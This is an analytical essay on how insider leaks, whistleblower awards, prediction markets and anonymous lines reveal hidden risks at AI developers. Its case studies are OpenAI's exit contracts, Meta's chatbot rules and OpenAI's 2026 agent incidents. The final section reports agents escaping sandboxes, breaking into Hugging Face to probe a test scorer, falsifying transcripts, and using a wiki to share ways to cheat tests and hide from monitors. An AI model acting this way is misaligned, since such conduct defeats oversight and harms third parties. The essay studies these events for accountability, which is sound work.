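# Leaks, whistleblower awards, prediction markets and anonymous lines as ways to reveal hidden risks at AI developers

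## Hidden safety information and four ways it gets out

Companies that develop advanced AI systems know more about the dangers of those systems than anyone outside. They run the tests, keep the incident logs and use new models internally before the public sees them, and the law requires them to publish only part of what they learn. Insiders reveal some of the rest. Insiders are current and former employees, contractors and outside evaluators with non-public knowledge of a developer. They can leak to the press, report to a regulator that pays awards, trade on a prediction market or use an anonymous reporting line. An insider who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the company, is a whistleblower.

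### What developers know and do not publish

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do, how well the protective measures work and how likely various harms are. They said the companies had only weak obligations to share some of this with governments, and none to share it with civil society. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 index that scored 14 large developers on public disclosure. The average score was 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about the measures against them.

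California has since passed SB 53, which makes the largest developers publish a safety framework (their written rules for managing catastrophic risk) and summaries of their risk assessments. But the statute (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) lets them redact trade secrets and security details. It also exempts their periodic reports on the risks of internal use from public-records requests.

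Outsiders see especially little of the models that a developer uses internally, for example to write code, run experiments or generate training data for the next model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists what companies ought to say about these models, which is also information an insider may have. The list includes the share of computing power that goes to internal models, how long they work without a human steering them, how many of the changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and whether staff have tested if a model can fool its monitors.

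Developers have legitimate reasons for withholding some of this. Competitors can infer from computing figures that a new model is coming, and a detailed account of the safeguards helps anyone who wants to evade them, including a misaligned model. Charnock and colleagues think developers could address most of these worries by publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators and trusted third parties in confidence. They concede that this does less for a company whose practices would simply look bad. Insider reports are hardest to replace in such cases.

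Security incidents can stay hidden too. OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face in 2026, and OpenAI disclosed it only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, as Koch (2026) points out in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah.

A company may also depart from its own safety policy. Drew reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that xAI's release of Grok Code Fast 1 violated a policy it had published the same month. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI rejected that reading but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. A watchdog can raise a dispute like this from what the company has published,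 but if a company skips a promised test and publishes nothing about it, only insiders are likely to know.

### Lawbreaking, lawful danger and opinion

An insider may have evidence of a broken law, evidence of a danger that breaks no law, or an opinion about risk. The four channels differ in which of these they can convey.

Evidence that a company broke the law is the easiest kind of hidden information to find a recipient for. If an employee can show that the company misled investors or hid an incident it had a duty to report, a regulator can act on the evidence and an award programme may pay for it. Most whistleblower protection also applies only to reports of lawbreaking. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the legal think tank LawAI, explains that California's general statute protects employees who report violations of any law or regulation. A federal law also lets people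 disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation.

Employees have less legal protection when they report a danger that breaks no law. In LawAI's example, a company's own tests show that its model, with a little jailbreaking (prompting that gets round its safeguards), gives very effective help to someone making a bioweapon. The company releases the model anyway. Unless the release violates some rule, California's general whistleblower statute doesn't protect a safety tester who warns the government. SB 53 extended protection to some staff, but only for dangers above a high threshold. OnLabor, a labour-law blog, describes a disclosure that would probably not meet that threshold: that some AI models can induce emotional attachments in users and contribute to psychotic episodes.

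What is illegal also changes. When Bommasani and colleagues wrote in June 2025, a company that released a model in violation of its own safety policy might well have broken no law. SB 53 now requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that an employee who reports such a breach is therefore reporting a violation of law. But LawAI argues that if the law protected only reports of broken company policies, companies would have a reason to write weak policies.

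An insider's opinion about risk might be that the safety team is too small, or that managers will not stop a release when they should. No document proves such an opinion, and no regulator can fine a company for it. A newspaper can print it, but it is much less persuasive if the insider stays anonymous, because readers will want to know whose opinion it is. A test report, by contrast, is worth about as much whoever sends it, once someone has confirmed that it is genuine. A non-disparagement clause, a contract term that forbids a person to criticise the company, also restricts opinions more directly than other kinds of information, and it can bind people who disclose nothing confidential.

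### The four channels

A leak is a disclosure of confidential information to the press or public without the company's permission. Leaks usually go to a reporter, who works with editors to check the documents, look for a second source and ask the company for comment. If an insider posts material directly online, readers have to judge it for themselves. Leaks can contain all three kinds of content, but the law gives leakers little protection. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, call protection for public disclosures "unprecedented in the US" and do not recommend that legislators try it.

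A whistleblower award, or bounty, is money a regulator pays to a person whose report led to a case, usually a share of the penalty. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, runs the best-known programme. The regulator's own investigators check the report, or tip. Because the money comes out of a penalty, a person who reports a serious danger gets no award if the danger breaks no law.

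In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a company announces a serious security breach by June. If it trades at 30 cents, traders put the chance at roughly 30%. An insider who knows of the breach can buy at 30 cents and push the price up. No one receives a report, so the public sees the price rise without learning why. The only checks are other traders, who can bet the other way, and eventually whether the announcement happens. Prediction markets work well for revealing opinions, because traders need money but not proof, and poorly for revealing documents.

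An anonymous reporting line is a phone, web or encrypted channel that accepts reports without the reporter's name. Some lines send reports to compliance staff or the board inside the company, as SB 53 now requires of large developers. Others send them to a regulator, as the European Union's tool for reports about AI does. Whoever receives a report also checks it, so a company with an internal line investigates itself.

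### A model of the insider's choice

A simple inequality captures much of what the insider has to weigh. Report if

pR + M > qL + C

p is the chance of payment and R is the reward. M is the moral value of reporting, measured as the money the insider would give up to get the matter to someone who will act. q is the chance that the company identifies and punishes the insider, L is the resulting loss of pay, shares and career, and C is the effort and expense of reporting, including any lawyer's fees.

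L is unusually large at AI companies because so much of the pay comes as shares. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data in which median total pay for Anthropic engineers is about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it in equity. OpenAI's stock compensation averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Fore (2026) calculated that Anthropic employees' holdings averaged roughly $44 million each when the company went public in November 2026. That average is a poor guide to what a recent hire holds, since at least 400 early employees hold $100 million or more. Employees who leave normally forfeit unvested shares, which they have not yet earned. Vested shares have sometimes been at risk too. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* describes how Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement.

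Suppose an engineer who is dismissed would lose $4 million of unvested shares and another $1 million in pay and prospects, so L is $5 million. Every figure in this example is invented, and the award row assumes that the company broke a law.

| Channel | pR | M | qL | C | Gain against cost | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 0 | $200,000 | 20% × $5m = $1,000,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 against $1,050,000 | Stay silent |
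| Award | 5% × $10m = $500,000 | $200,000 | 10% × $5m = $500,000 | $100,000 | $700,000 against $600,000 | Report |
| Prediction market | 90% × $20,000 = $18,000 | $20,000 | 1% × $5m = $50,000 | $5,000 | $38,000 against $55,000 | Stay silent |
| Anonymous line | 0 | $200,000 | 2% × $5m = $100,000 | $20,000 | $200,000 against $120,000 | Report |

The award raises pR, but it fails if the danger is lawful, because p drops to zero and the remaining $200,000 does not cover the $600,000. It also fails if crowding out, in which the offer of money weakens the moral motive, pushes M below $100,000. The anonymous line lowers q. The market also lowers q and adds a small profit, but it reduces M because moving a price is a weak way to warn anyone. A leak leaves q high, but M is larger for an insider who believes that only publicity will make the company act.

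Ganz and Koch call the expectation that nothing will happen "the primary deterrent to whistleblowing". If the engineer thinks the anonymous line has only an even chance of leading to action, M halves to $100,000, and the engineer again prefers to stay silent.

L matters more than anything else in the table. Without a reward, the engineer leaks only if q is below (M − C)/L, which is 3%. If L were $500,000, the same engineer would accept a 30% risk. Anti-retaliation laws reduce L by letting dismissed employees sue for what they lost. Ganz and Koch think courts would probably include lost equity, but they want this written into statute. Selling shares also lowers L, because the employer can't take the proceeds.

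Nobody can look up q directly. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports one former engineer's allegation in a lawsuit. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026. The researchers say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety, while the company says they mishandled sensitive information. Insiders' beliefs about q are easier to see. Of the thirteen people who signed the 2024 letter, six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The content of a report also matters, because removing the sender's name hides very little if only five people have opened the file.

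The model leaves out several factors. It treats a 10% chance of losing $5 million as equal to a certain loss of $500,000, though most people would fear the gamble more. For an employee on a work visa, L can include losing the right to stay in the country. Loyalty works against M, and *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) lists both loyalty and fear of retaliation as reasons insiders keep quiet about misconduct.

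### Five questions to ask of any channel

The inequality covers the insider's side of the matter. It does not cover what everyone else gets from the channel, or what false reports cost them. A fair comparison needs answers to five questions:

- What can the channel carry: evidence of lawbreaking, evidence of lawful danger, opinion, or some mixture?
- What does the insider gain, in money or in the prospect that someone will act?
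- What does the insider risk, and how likely is it?
- What filters out false reports, both knowing lies and honest mistakes?
- What has come out through the channel so far?

The answers can conflict. For example, full anonymity lowers the risk to an insider, but it also lowers the risk to someone who lies and makes it harder for an investigator to ask follow-up questions.

### Why success is hard to measure

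The last question has the worst data. A channel's success rate is the number of hidden risks it brought out divided by the number that existed, and nobody knows the second number because risks that stayed hidden leave no record. Five reports in a year could come from a company with six serious problems or from one with sixty. If there are no reports, the company could be safe, or its staff could be afraid to report.

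Figures from other industries have the same problem. Ganz and Koch write that whistleblower protections surface 40% of fraud, against 16.5% for internal audits, citing Katyal's 2018 law-review article *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. These percentages can only be shares of detected fraud. If investigators found 100 frauds and another 900 went unnoticed, whistleblowers would have exposed 40 out of 1,000, or 4%. We can still conclude that whistleblowers expose more fraud than internal audits do, but not that they expose nearly half of all fraud.

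A working channel may also produce fewer reports over time, because managers who expect exposure disclose problems themselves or avoid causing them. One partial check on a channel is to take incidents that came to light some other way, such as a breach the victim discovered, and see whether an insider had reported them earlier. This finds some of the channel's failures, but only for incidents that outsiders can detect.

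An employee's warning sent to the state under SB 53 in 2026 could have changed a company's conduct without leaving any public trace. The law exempts such reports from public-records requests, and the Attorney General's yearly summaries of them, which are anonymised and aggregated, begin only in 2027.

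## Leaked documents: OpenAI's exit agreements and Meta's chatbot rules

Leaks are easier to study than confidential reports because what a newspaper prints stays public. In two leaks from AI developers, reporters obtained company documents as well as accounts from former employees. In May 2024, Vox published the agreements OpenAI gave to departing staff, and in August 2025, Reuters described Meta's rules for its chatbots.

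### OpenAI's exit papers

OpenAI's staff earn their shares in instalments. McKenzie, in *Reporting on tech with Kelsey Piper*, a podcast interview with the reporter who broke the story, describes the technology industry's usual schedule. An employee gets nothing during the first year, a quarter of the shares at the end of it, and the rest monthly over the next three years. People in the industry think of vested shares much as they think of salary already in the bank.

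OpenAI attached a condition to those shares. Piper (2024) revealed the terms on 17 May 2024 in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. Departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company or admit that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

The secrecy clause helps explain why this went on for so long. Piper told McKenzie that she had heard rumours of a non-disparagement agreement years earlier, but only recently learned that OpenAI was using vested equity to make people sign it. Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had left in April 2024 without signing, so he was not bound by the clause, only by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted on joining. On 11 May he wrote on the forum LessWrong that the equity he was giving up came to about 85% of his family's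 net worth, according to AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers at AI companies.

After Piper's article appeared, OpenAI told her that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. She asked whether this was a change of policy, and a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." A day later Sam Altman, the chief executive, acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He apologised and wrote that he had not known about it.

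On 22 May Vox published the documents. Chief strategy officer Jason Kwon had signed the separation letter, under which departing employees were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep their vested units. In April 2023 Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that handles OpenAI's equity. Under those papers, OpenAI could, at its sole discretion, reduce a dismissed employee's vested holdings to zero. Altman's signature doesn't prove that he read every clause, but when Vox asked how the clauses could have got there without his knowledge, OpenAI did not directly answer.

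Letters and emails showed how the company used these terms. In two cases the exit offer expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to review the papers, a representative insisted on the deadline. OpenAI told a second employee, who wanted two more weeks, that not signing "could impact your equity". After a third refused the first agreement and went to a lawyer, OpenAI threatened instead to exclude him from future tender offers unless he signed. Tender offers are occasional events at which shareholders in a private company can sell their shares for cash. OpenAI could therefore keep its promise never to cancel anyone's shares and still make their practical value depend on a signature.

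The company quickly gave way on most of this. On 23 May, six days after the first article, it wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company also dropped the promise not to criticise it from its standard exit papers, and released former employees from that promise unless it had made the same promise to them. Its assurance on tender offers was weaker. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work" and that the company did not expect this to change, which doesn't rule out excluding someone for what they have said.

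It is unclear how many people the release reached. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post that tracked the clauses, puts the number of former employees once bound by them in the hundreds. AIWI cites an estimate of more than 500 and counts five who have publicly confirmed their release. Five is a minimum, since released employees have no duty to announce it. But people still under the agreement could not say so, which makes it hard to tell whether those who have stayed silent were released.

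At least one competitor followed. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in July 2024 that his company had been removing similar terms from its severance agreements since the start of June and would not enforce the old ones.

What the leak exposed was an obstacle to reporting danger. It contained no test result, no incident and no evidence about any model.

### The Right to Warn letter and the complaint to the SEC

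Kokotajlo and another former OpenAI employee, Daniel Ziegler, organised the Right to Warn letter of June 2024. Its signatories asked AI companies to commit not to use contracts or vested pay to stop people criticising them over risks. They also asked companies to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to tolerate open criticism that doesn't reveal trade secrets. Finally, they asked companies not to retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

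The last request in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* concerns leaks directly. It asks that employees remain free to take their concerns to the public until an adequate anonymous process exists, but accepts that they should try that process first once it does. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and pointed to an anonymous hotline it had opened in April.

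The letter came with no documents and described no specific incident. The technology newsletter Platformer raised this complaint in a headline, *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* The letter may have lacked such details partly for legal reasons. OpenAI had released former staff from a promise not to criticise it, but not from their duty of confidentiality. A former employee could now call the company reckless, but could not safely publish a test report that might persuade a sceptic.

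Some insiders had meanwhile taken the contracts to a regulator. On 1 July 2024 the lawyer Stephen Kohn wrote to the chair of the SEC on behalf of one or more anonymous whistleblowers, who had recently filed a formal complaint. Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) lists what they alleged:

- OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports of securities violations to the SEC.
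- Staff needed the company's consent before they disclosed confidential information to federal authorities.
- The company required secrecy about agreements that themselves contained violations.
- Employees had to give up any whistleblower award they might earn.

If the agreements contained these terms, they would break the SEC's rule against impeding whistleblowers. Kohn asked the agency to fine even companies that had since corrected their contracts, and to pay awards to people who report such contracts. His letter also leaked. The Washington Post obtained it from a congressional source, and Senator Chuck Grassley's office gave a copy to the Associated Press. OpenAI replied, in comments quoted by PYMNTS, that its whistleblower policy protected lawful disclosures and that the company had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

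Five senators wrote to Altman that month, asking him to commit not to enforce the agreements and to remove anything else in them that could penalise staff for raising concerns. On 1 August, Grassley (2024) asked how many employees had sought permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, whether OpenAI had granted it, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced.

AIWI found no public disclosure of whether the SEC acted on the OpenAI complaint. The SEC usually investigates in confidence, so it may have dropped the complaint or may still be working on it. The agency still enforces the rule. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) reports that the SEC fined the retailer Foot Locker over separation agreements that discouraged senior staff from reporting.

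Press coverage led OpenAI to change the contracts within a week. More than two years later, the public still can't see what the SEC did about them. The comparison is a little unfair to the SEC, which would have to establish a violation, whereas a newspaper needed only to embarrass OpenAI. The SEC can also impose penalties.

AIWI also links the episode to the whistleblower provisions of SB 53 and to the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Grassley introduced in May 2025. In a newsletter about its case studies, however, AIWI concedes that the direct link between Kokotajlo's case and these measures is unknown.

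### Meta's chatbot rules

In August 2025, Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025) described an internal Meta document that set standards for the behaviour of the assistant Meta AI and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. The reporter, Jeff Horwitz, had reviewed the document, which was titled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards" and ran to more than 200 pages. According to AIWI, Meta's legal and engineering teams and its chief ethicist had approved it.

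Staff who built and trained the chatbots used these rules to decide which outputs were acceptable. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". They also let it generate false medical information and help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. The Verge's *Meta’s AI policies let chatbots get romantic with minors* gives one of the permitted replies, in which a chatbot admires the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. But the rules prohibited a chatbot from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

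Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and said that, after Reuters sent questions earlier that month, it had removed the passages permitting chatbots to flirt with children. So the reporter's questions were enough to get part of the document changed before the story was published.

After publication, 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies and a Senate investigation began, according to AIWI's newsletter. Reuters later published stories about fraudulent advertising, also based on internal Meta documents. Horwitz and his colleague Engen Tham won a Pulitzer Prize for their reporting on the company, and the citation mentions both scams and AI manipulation of children.

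The chatbot rules may not have broken any law. Evelyn Douek, who teaches at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that they raised unsettled legal and ethical questions. She distinguished between a platform that lets a user post troubling material and a company whose own product generates it. An insider who took the rules to an award programme would have had to identify a violation first, but Reuters could report on them simply because readers would find them alarming.

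Meta's document showed which replies its chatbots were allowed to give, but not how often children received them. eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children* notes that the document described acceptable outputs as not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". Similarly, the exit papers proved that OpenAI threatened people's equity, but not that it cancelled any. OpenAI maintained that it never did, and the published papers don't contradict that.

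### How reporters check a document

A reporter who receives a confidential document has to check that it is genuine and current and means what it seems to mean. Piper described how she did this for OpenAI's papers. She began with a termination contract that offered a departing employee nothing for signing except the equity they already owned. She then read the second agreement OpenAI sent to the employee who challenged the first. OpenAI had cited its incorporation papers as the source of its authority, so she read those too. They did appear to grant it, and all three signatures on the signature page were Altman's. A forger would have had to invent all of these papers and make them consistent with one another.

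She also needed to know whether the terms were normal, since OpenAI had told one employee that it was "just doing things by the book". She spoke to four experts in employment law, including Chambord Benton-Hayes, who called a threat to claw back vested equity "egregious and unusual". Piper also questioned OpenAI. Vox reproduced key documents alongside the article and a day later added three versions of the exit papers, which hundreds of former employees could then compare with their own copies.

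A company that receives such questions can confirm the document, deny it, dispute the interpretation or decline to answer. A false denial is risky when many people have a copy, because any of them can expose it. OpenAI had given departing employees its exit papers for years, and Meta's rules had circulated among the staff who trained its products. If only five people had seen a document, the company could more safely decline to comment, and the reporter would have to find a second source among the other four.

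Testimony without documents is easier to dispute. Grassley's letter recounts a July 2024 Washington Post article in which employees said OpenAI had "squeezed" its safety testing of GPT-4o to meet a launch date. Readers could not see the testing schedule, so they had to judge what "squeezed" meant and whether the employees were right. They had much less to judge when Vox published a signed document containing a 60-day deadline.

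In both leaks, outsiders could also judge the central fact without knowing anything about AI. Piper told McKenzie that what she found would be objectionable at any technology company. Parents don't need to understand how a language model works to object to a chatbot flirting with a child. A leaked evaluation in which a model fooled its monitors in 4% of trials could be much more important, but it probably wouldn't provoke the same reaction, because readers would need an expert to tell them it was important.

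### What leaks miss and what they give away

Newspapers therefore favour hidden information that is new and easy to explain, and a slow decline in the quality of safety testing may be neither. This selection also makes leaks look more effective than they are. Six of the cases AIWI studied have a publicly known whistleblower, and it reports that some company-level change followed in all six. But AIWI chose its case studies from more than 70 cases it had reviewed, and an insider whose documents no editor wanted would probably not have been among them.

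Leaked documents can also mislead when they lack context. One of the later Reuters stories, reproduced in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, reported an internal Meta projection that about 10% of its 2024 revenue would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, replied that the documents gave "a selective view" and that the estimate had wrongly included many legitimate ads. He said Meta had since arrived at a lower figure but declined to give it. He may have been right, but because Meta withheld that figure, readers have little to go on except the leaked one.

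The two main leaks, of contracts and of content rules, seem to have revealed little that a competitor or an attacker could use. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought it understandable that Meta kept its rules confidential, but considered such documents some of the best descriptions of how these systems can be expected to behave.

A report on how to get past a model's safeguards would be much harder to print, because the details that prove the danger could also help someone cause harm. The reporter can leave them out, but then readers have to trust the reporter. OpenAI (2026) distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, and cites national security as a reason to keep prohibiting employees from revealing trade secrets, except where the law protects the disclosure.

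OpenAI's treatment of leaks has otherwise changed little. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) says staff may report to an outside authority without notifying the company, and promises no retaliation for good-faith reports. It also lists leaks to the media as an example of misconduct. The policy notes that the law may protect public disclosure by staff in the European Union in limited circumstances, for instance when someone has already reported the matter and no appropriate action followed in time.

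Companies can also get better at finding leakers. According to a February 2026 disclosure described in AIWI's newsletter, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, email and documents. The team used it to compare news articles with internal material and work out which employees had access to the leaked information.

An example shows why this is effective. Suppose 200 employees opened one of the files behind a story and 150 opened another. Either list alone is too long to be much use. But if only six people appear on both, the company has six suspects, and a third file might narrow them to one. In the model of the insider's choice, q has risen sharply even though the insider wasn't careless. Reporters can respond by quoting less or using fewer files, but this weakens the evidence that made the leak convincing.

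A company can also restrict documents to fewer people. That makes leaks rarer and leakers easier to trace, and it leaves fewer employees able to notice that something is wrong.

### What happened to the sources

Vox attributed the exit papers to former employees but did not name them. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI ever identified them. Unusually for leakers, some of them probably had money at stake, because publication helped to protect any OpenAI shares they still held. Even less is known about whoever gave Meta's rules to Reuters.

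More is known about the people who used their names. Kokotajlo expected to lose his equity, but OpenAI contacted him within three hours of Piper's first article, and the following week it told former staff that it had not cancelled anyone's units. He now runs the AI Futures Project. Of the others who signed the June letter openly, Neel Nanda still works at Google DeepMind, where he leads a research team, and Ziegler and William Saunders have moved to Anthropic.

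These outcomes are probably better than average. Six of the seven named signatories had already left the companies they were criticising, and several had skills that other AI organisations wanted. The four anonymous signatories who still worked at OpenAI had more to lose, and there is no public account of what happened to them. If a company quietly dismissed an employee for leaking, both the company and the employee might prefer not to mention it.

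## The AI agent incidents of 2026: how each became known

Between May and July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents got into computer systems without permission and took over a German website. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, running programs and using websites. This section covers who told the public about each incident and whether an insider had done so earlier.

| Where | When it happened | When OpenAI knew | Who made it public | Delay |
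|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data | From 11 July | Staff saw early signs in late May; OpenAI traced the breach to its own agents on 20 July | The victim, on 16 July; OpenAI named itself on 21 July | 5 days from the breach to the first announcement |
| DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers | From mid-May, for about two months | Weeks before September, according to unnamed sources | Outside researchers and Reuters, on 4 September | About 16 weeks from the start |
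| A statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance | 19 June | By 12 August | Australia's prime minister, on 23 September | 96 days from the breach, 42 from OpenAI's own record of it |

As far as outsiders can tell, no insider was the first to reveal any of the three incidents. But insiders added something important to the story of the German site.

### Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using 898 practice tasks and fewer safeguards than its public products have. It ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet and apart from each other, but they found ways to reach the internet and leave each other messages. From 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers, where they obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. A model that OpenAI never intended to release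 did most of this.

Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. It could tell that an AI agent system was responsible but not which model was behind it (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). OpenAI didn't know either, according to its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 19 July an alert about its own systems led OpenAI to investigate. The next day its staff connected their findings to Hugging Face, and on 21 July OpenAI said publicly that the agents were its own.

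If this is right, OpenAI disclosed its role about a day after discovering it, and the victim disclosed the incident earlier because it had noticed it earlier. The same account also includes the more damaging admission that a team inside OpenAI had seen an agent in late May using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. The leaders who handled a related outage on 5 July didn't know about the message board or what it meant. Their repair of the affected system happened to erase the agents' messages, and the tests resumed. The agents had a new message board by 8 July and were inside Hugging Face three days later.

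So about six weeks before the breach, some insiders already had relevant information. At that point, they needed to make someone with the authority to stop the tests understand what they had seen, which didn't require a newspaper or a regulator. OpenAI blames weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings, but doesn't say whether anyone on that team tried to raise the alarm. They may have tried and been ignored, or the behaviour may have looked like one more oddity in a busy research programme.

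OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run. Automated monitors that read the models' written reasoning now also page researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company calculates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach, though it made this calculation in hindsight, about behaviour it had already studied. Still, an automated alert doesn't depend on an insider deciding that speaking up is worth the trouble.

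### METR's investigation and its terms

OpenAI also let outsiders look at the evidence. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR published the resulting report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report. Unlike leakers, the evaluators had OpenAI's permission to publish.

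The investigators worked from more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They also found that many agents already had a way to produce the answers to the test. The agents broke into Hugging Face mostly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they wrongly believed it would check how they had got the answers. This corrected a common account, in which they broke in to steal the answers.

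The investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, so that a record showed a different command from the one the agent had run. All the falsification they saw was small in scale. They warned that there was too much material for three people to read, so they had relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable.

A leak could not easily have produced findings like these. METR could count how often such cases occurred. A leaker might release a few alarming transcripts, but readers wouldn't know whether they were typical.

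In exchange, OpenAI decided what the investigators would look at. It set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and they concentrated on the last week. That left out the earlier incidents during training, how OpenAI had handled its investigation, and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own research systems, which lasted until 19 July. METR therefore didn't check the company's account of who knew what in May, which matters most for judging whether an insider's warning failed. OpenAI says outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped validate its understanding of the incident.

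OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. METR states that the company removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning in the public report, while the private version has more than a hundred. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by METR's estimate.

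Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, quotes several critics of this arrangement. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, said the terms made a truly independent investigation impossible. David Krueger of the University of Montreal said that groups like METR depend for future access on the companies they investigate, and have to weigh how hard they can push.

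METR largely concedes Krueger's point. In a footnote, the investigators say they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. There is also some evidence that OpenAI acted in good faith. The original plan was for two days on site, and the company invited the team back twice, the second time to fill gaps the investigators had complained about. It seems reasonable to trust the report on what the agents did, but to look elsewhere for an independent judgement of how OpenAI's managers acted.

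### The German wiki

DseWiki is a little-used site that anyone can edit. OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to it, using its pages to share ways of cheating on tests and hiding from human monitors. When a moderator began deleting the pages in June, the agents made backups.

Sydney Von Arx, who heads the nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found the edits in late August while searching the web for signs of unauthorised agents. They shared their report with Reuters, which published *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) on 4 September.

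The researchers had to infer that the agents were OpenAI's. About half the accounts had names that suggested the company, although anyone can choose a username. Server logs pointed to Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, as do many others. The best clue was that the activity stopped abruptly after people or organisations linked to OpenAI visited the site. This also suggested that the company had found out, but it didn't show what its managers knew or decided to do.

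Reuters got that from unnamed sources. Two people familiar with the matter said OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face. Four people said some of OpenAI's investigators had wanted to look more widely at this kind of activity but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers.

OpenAI's later statements support the claim that it already knew about the incident. The company confirmed the incident the day after the story appeared, but it did not immediately answer questions about what it had known or why it had waited, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that the company said it had not disclosed the episode because it resembled others it had already shared. This explanation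 implies that OpenAI knew about the episode when it decided not to disclose it.

The claim about the lawyers is unresolved. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident. The allegation was broader than that, namely that lawyers and other colleagues had resisted a wider inquiry. Emails or meeting minutes could settle the matter, but none have been published.

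Allegations from unnamed sources can also grow as people repeat them. Reuters attributed the claim about the delay to "people familiar with the matter". Three days later, Nolan gave a more serious account, in which OpenAI employees had known for weeks and executives had pressured them to keep quiet. Readers can't ask the sources which version is right, because they don't know who the sources are.

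OpenAI said it had stayed silent because it classed the wiki episode as misalignment, meaning that a model had failed to follow human intentions, and not as a security incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* considers this a real distinction, since the Hugging Face breach had security consequences for another company. The distinction is less convincing from the point of view of the moderator who spent June deleting pages. OpenAI also said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, and promised to publish its own framework.

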